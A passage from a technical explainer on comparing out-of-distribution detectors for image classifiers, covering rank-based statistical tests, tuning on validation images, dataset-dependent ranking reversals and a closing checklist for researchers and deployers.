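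The term (k + 1)/2 is the mean rank every detector would have if none were better than the others.

For Zhao and colleagues' eight networks and ten detectors, the mean ranks by FPR95 range from 3.9 for ODIN and DICE to 7.9 for VRA-P and ASH-P. The ten mean ranks give Q = 19.6, which exceeds the usual 5% cut-off of 16.9. This is evidence that the detectors are not all equally good, but it doesn't show which ones differ.

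Claros Olivares and Brockmeier compare the detectors in pairs with Conover's test. They connect two detectors if the test finds no significant difference between them, then look for groups in which every pair is connected. Groups can overlap. If A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C, then A and B form one group and B and C form another.

In the eight-network example, Conover's test separates two detectors only if their mean ranks differ by at least about 2.8. The leading group then contains every detector except ASH-S, ASH-P and VRA-P. However, ten detectors form 45 pairs, and 45 tests at the 5% level would produce about two false alarms even if all the detectors were equally good. After a Holm correction, which guards against this, no pair differs significantly. Eight networks are too few to name a best detector, and ODIN's lead of 0.3 points over DICE in mean FPR95 is little evidence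 that it is better.

Statistically tied detectors aren't necessarily interchangeable. MSP and DICE are both in the leading group, but on ResNet-50 they differ by 24 points. ODIN and DICE have the same mean rank, but ODIN's largest regret is 6 points higher.

The Friedman test assumes that the networks are independent, but these are not, because the six transformers and Mixers come in pairs that differ in size. Training the same recipe with several seeds can create the same problem. Eight recipes with three seeds each produce 24 networks, but not 24 independent tests of how well a detector works with a new recipe. One solution is to average each detector's results over the seeds before ranking, and to report the spread between seeds separately.

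### Fixed settings or retuned settings?

Testing a detector with fixed settings shows whether it works on a new network without retuning, while retuning it on each network shows how well it could work there if the operator had suitable validation images.

Retuning a detector for each network can change its results greatly. VRA, which clips large features and sets small ones to zero, had an AUROC of 17.6% on the base-size Swin with the fixed cut-offs that Zhao and colleagues used. Kim and colleagues retuned the cut-offs for each network and obtained 71.8%. The two studies used different OOD sets, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of 54 points. Retuning helped ASH-S much less on the same architecture, where its AUROC was 19.3% in the earlier study and 23.6% in the later one. Poor settings therefore explain most of VRA's failure on the Swin, but not most of ASH-S's. On ViT-B/16, even the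 retuned VRA reached only 41.4%.

Most retuning requires OOD images. Earlier researchers often took these from the test set, which inflated their results. Zhang and colleagues set aside separate validation images for OpenOOD v1.5. For ImageNet, they use 5,000 ID images and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O. The software tries a list of settings and keeps the one with the highest validation AUROC.

The validation and test images share no OOD classes, but they can still resemble each other. Some validation images come from OpenImage-O, and the rest of that dataset is one of the three far-OOD test sets. For the CIFAR benchmarks, Tiny ImageNet supplies both the validation images and some of the near-OOD test images. Tuning on these validation images exposes a detector to the general style of some test images, an advantage it wouldn't have with an unexpected object on a sorting line.

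Krumpl and colleagues measured how much the choice of validation images can affect multi-layer Mahalanobis distance, a detector whose layer weights are tuned on OOD images. Tuning gave more weight to shallow layers on a histopathology task, middle layers on endoscopic video and deep layers on ImageNet. Even replacing SSB-hard with NINCO as the ImageNet validation set changed the weights. The detector's average AUROC was 98.4% on three medical tasks but only 54.4% on ImageNet.

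Their own detector, PRISM, uses no OOD images for tuning. It combines features from several layers into one vector and finds the 512 directions in which ID images vary most. It then multiplies the Mahalanobis distance within those directions by the squared length of the vector's component outside them. The team used these settings for every task and compared PRISM with 22 detectors, tuning those that needed it by each benchmark's own rules. PRISM's average AUROC was 93.9%, compared with 89.1% for Mahalanobis++, the next best.

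This is good evidence that PRISM's settings carry over between kinds of image. The main comparison uses only one network for each task, so it provides less evidence that they carry over between networks. Fixed settings may also have been tuned at some point. Using 512 directions gave the lowest average FPR95 of the four numbers tested on these same benchmarks, although AUROC varied by less than half a point.

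Comparisons should also give detectors similar opportunities for tuning. Kim and colleagues tuned three settings together for LAPS, which clips each feature to its own range, and one for SCALE, while MSP has no settings to tune. A detector with more settings has more chances to fit the validation images, so authors should publish the values they tried as well as the ones they chose.

### The images can reverse the order too

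Even on a fixed network, the best detector can depend on the OOD images. For example, a classifier might separate two classes at zero on a number line. Its training points are at −9, −5 and −1 for one class and at 1, 5 and 9 for the other, and new ID points are at −7, −3, 3 and 7. One detector uses the classifier's confidence, which grows with distance from zero. Another uses the distance to the nearest training point, which is 2 for each new ID point.

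An OOD point at 20 gets a higher confidence than any ID point, so the confidence detector accepts it, but the distance detector rejects it because it is 11 away from the nearest training point. The confidence detector rejects an OOD point at 0 because its confidence is as low as possible, but the distance detector accepts it because it is only 1 away from a training point.

In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) constructed two-dimensional datasets that produce the same two kinds of failure. On one dataset, MSP had an AUROC of 0% and nearest-point distance had 100%. On the other, MSP had 100% and nearest-point distance had 32.5%.

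They found similar inconsistency with real images. They trained ResNet-34s on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers, and tested 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than ODIN on 12 pairs when the networks were trained on all the images, but on only three when they were trained on 10% of them. They attribute the reversal to the difficulty of estimating the covariance from so little data. With 512 features, the covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct values, and a tenth of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images. Training on fewer images also changes the network, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of estimating the covariance poorly.

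Results were still inconsistent after tuning with OOD images. With this tuning, Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on 11 pairs using all the training data and on 6 using a tenth of it. Tajwar and colleagues concluded that OOD detection is too broad a problem to have one best method, and recommended studying more specific settings.

Detector rankings can also change with the ID data. On the ResNet-18s that Zhang and colleagues trained, ASH had the highest far-OOD AUROC of the post-hoc detectors (93.9%) when the ID data were 200 ImageNet classes, but it scored 12 points below MSP when the ID data were CIFAR-10. A comparison that varies only the network can therefore mislead in the same way as one that varies only the images.

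### Are these detectors measuring the right thing?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better comparisons can't fix a more basic problem, which is that neither logit-based nor feature-based detectors measure the probability that an image came from a different source. Logit-based detectors measure how uncertain a classifier is about which known class to choose, and feature-based detectors measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images.

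In one experiment, a ResNet-18 trained to classify airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy. When the OOD images were dogs, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. The network produced almost the same features for dogs and cats because its training didn't require it to distinguish them.

Li and colleagues also estimate how much of a system's error comes from the network and how much from the detector. They train a linear classifier on the features of labelled ID and OOD images, then measure its AUROC on new images. They call it an oracle because it uses OOD labels that a real detector wouldn't have. If the oracle reaches 92% and Mahalanobis distance reaches 80%, the features account for 8 of the missing 20 points and the detector for the other 12. Authors could add this calculation to any comparison across networks.

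The detector was often responsible for a large share of the shortfall. On four ImageNet networks, computing Mahalanobis distance from only the most useful feature directions raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. Choosing those directions required OOD images, and directions that suited one OOD set could make detection worse on another. The features also limited detection. Even with a very large DINOv2 network, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on a difficult near-OOD set.

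The team calls the oracle's error irreducible, which is too strong because the oracle uses only penultimate features and separates them with a flat boundary. A curved boundary might do better, as might features from earlier layers, which detectors such as GRAM and PRISM use. The argument shows that nothing in ordinary classifier training guarantees that unfamiliar images will have unusual features or low confidence. When they do, existing scores can still work well despite being indirect measures, as the AUROCs above 90% on many far-OOD sets show.

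Adding an "other" class to the classifier addresses the right question more directly, but how well this works depends on the examples used to train that class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It flagged bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often missed hamsters and mice.

They also ask developers to decide whether a system should flag altered images of known classes or classify them as usual. A sorting line, for example, may need to accept a carrot even when its image is blurred. Zhang and colleagues counted corrupted and restyled images of known classes as ID and found that all current detectors struggle. A comparison should state which kind of change the detector should reject.

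### A checklist

Authors who compare detectors should:

- name the exact weights, preprocessing and code version, as well as the architecture
- state whether the claim is about one network, an average or the worst case
- choose the networks and their weights in the average before seeing the results
- publish FPR95 and AUROC for every combination of network, detector and OOD set, with regret as a supplement
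- train several seeds where they can afford to, and run all detectors on the same trained networks
- give results with fixed settings and with retuned ones, and describe the validation images and the search
- include MSP and the maximum logit, which need no tuning
- report statistical ties instead of naming a winner by a fraction of a point.

Deployers who change a model should:

- treat new weights as a new system, even if the architecture and accuracy are the same
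- recalculate stored class means, covariances, reference features and clipping limits
- set a new threshold on ID images, then check the false-alarm rate on other ID images
- rerun the old detector and at least one simple alternative on any unfamiliar images collected in use, and on blank, striped and noisy ones
- keep the old system available until the new one has passed these checks.
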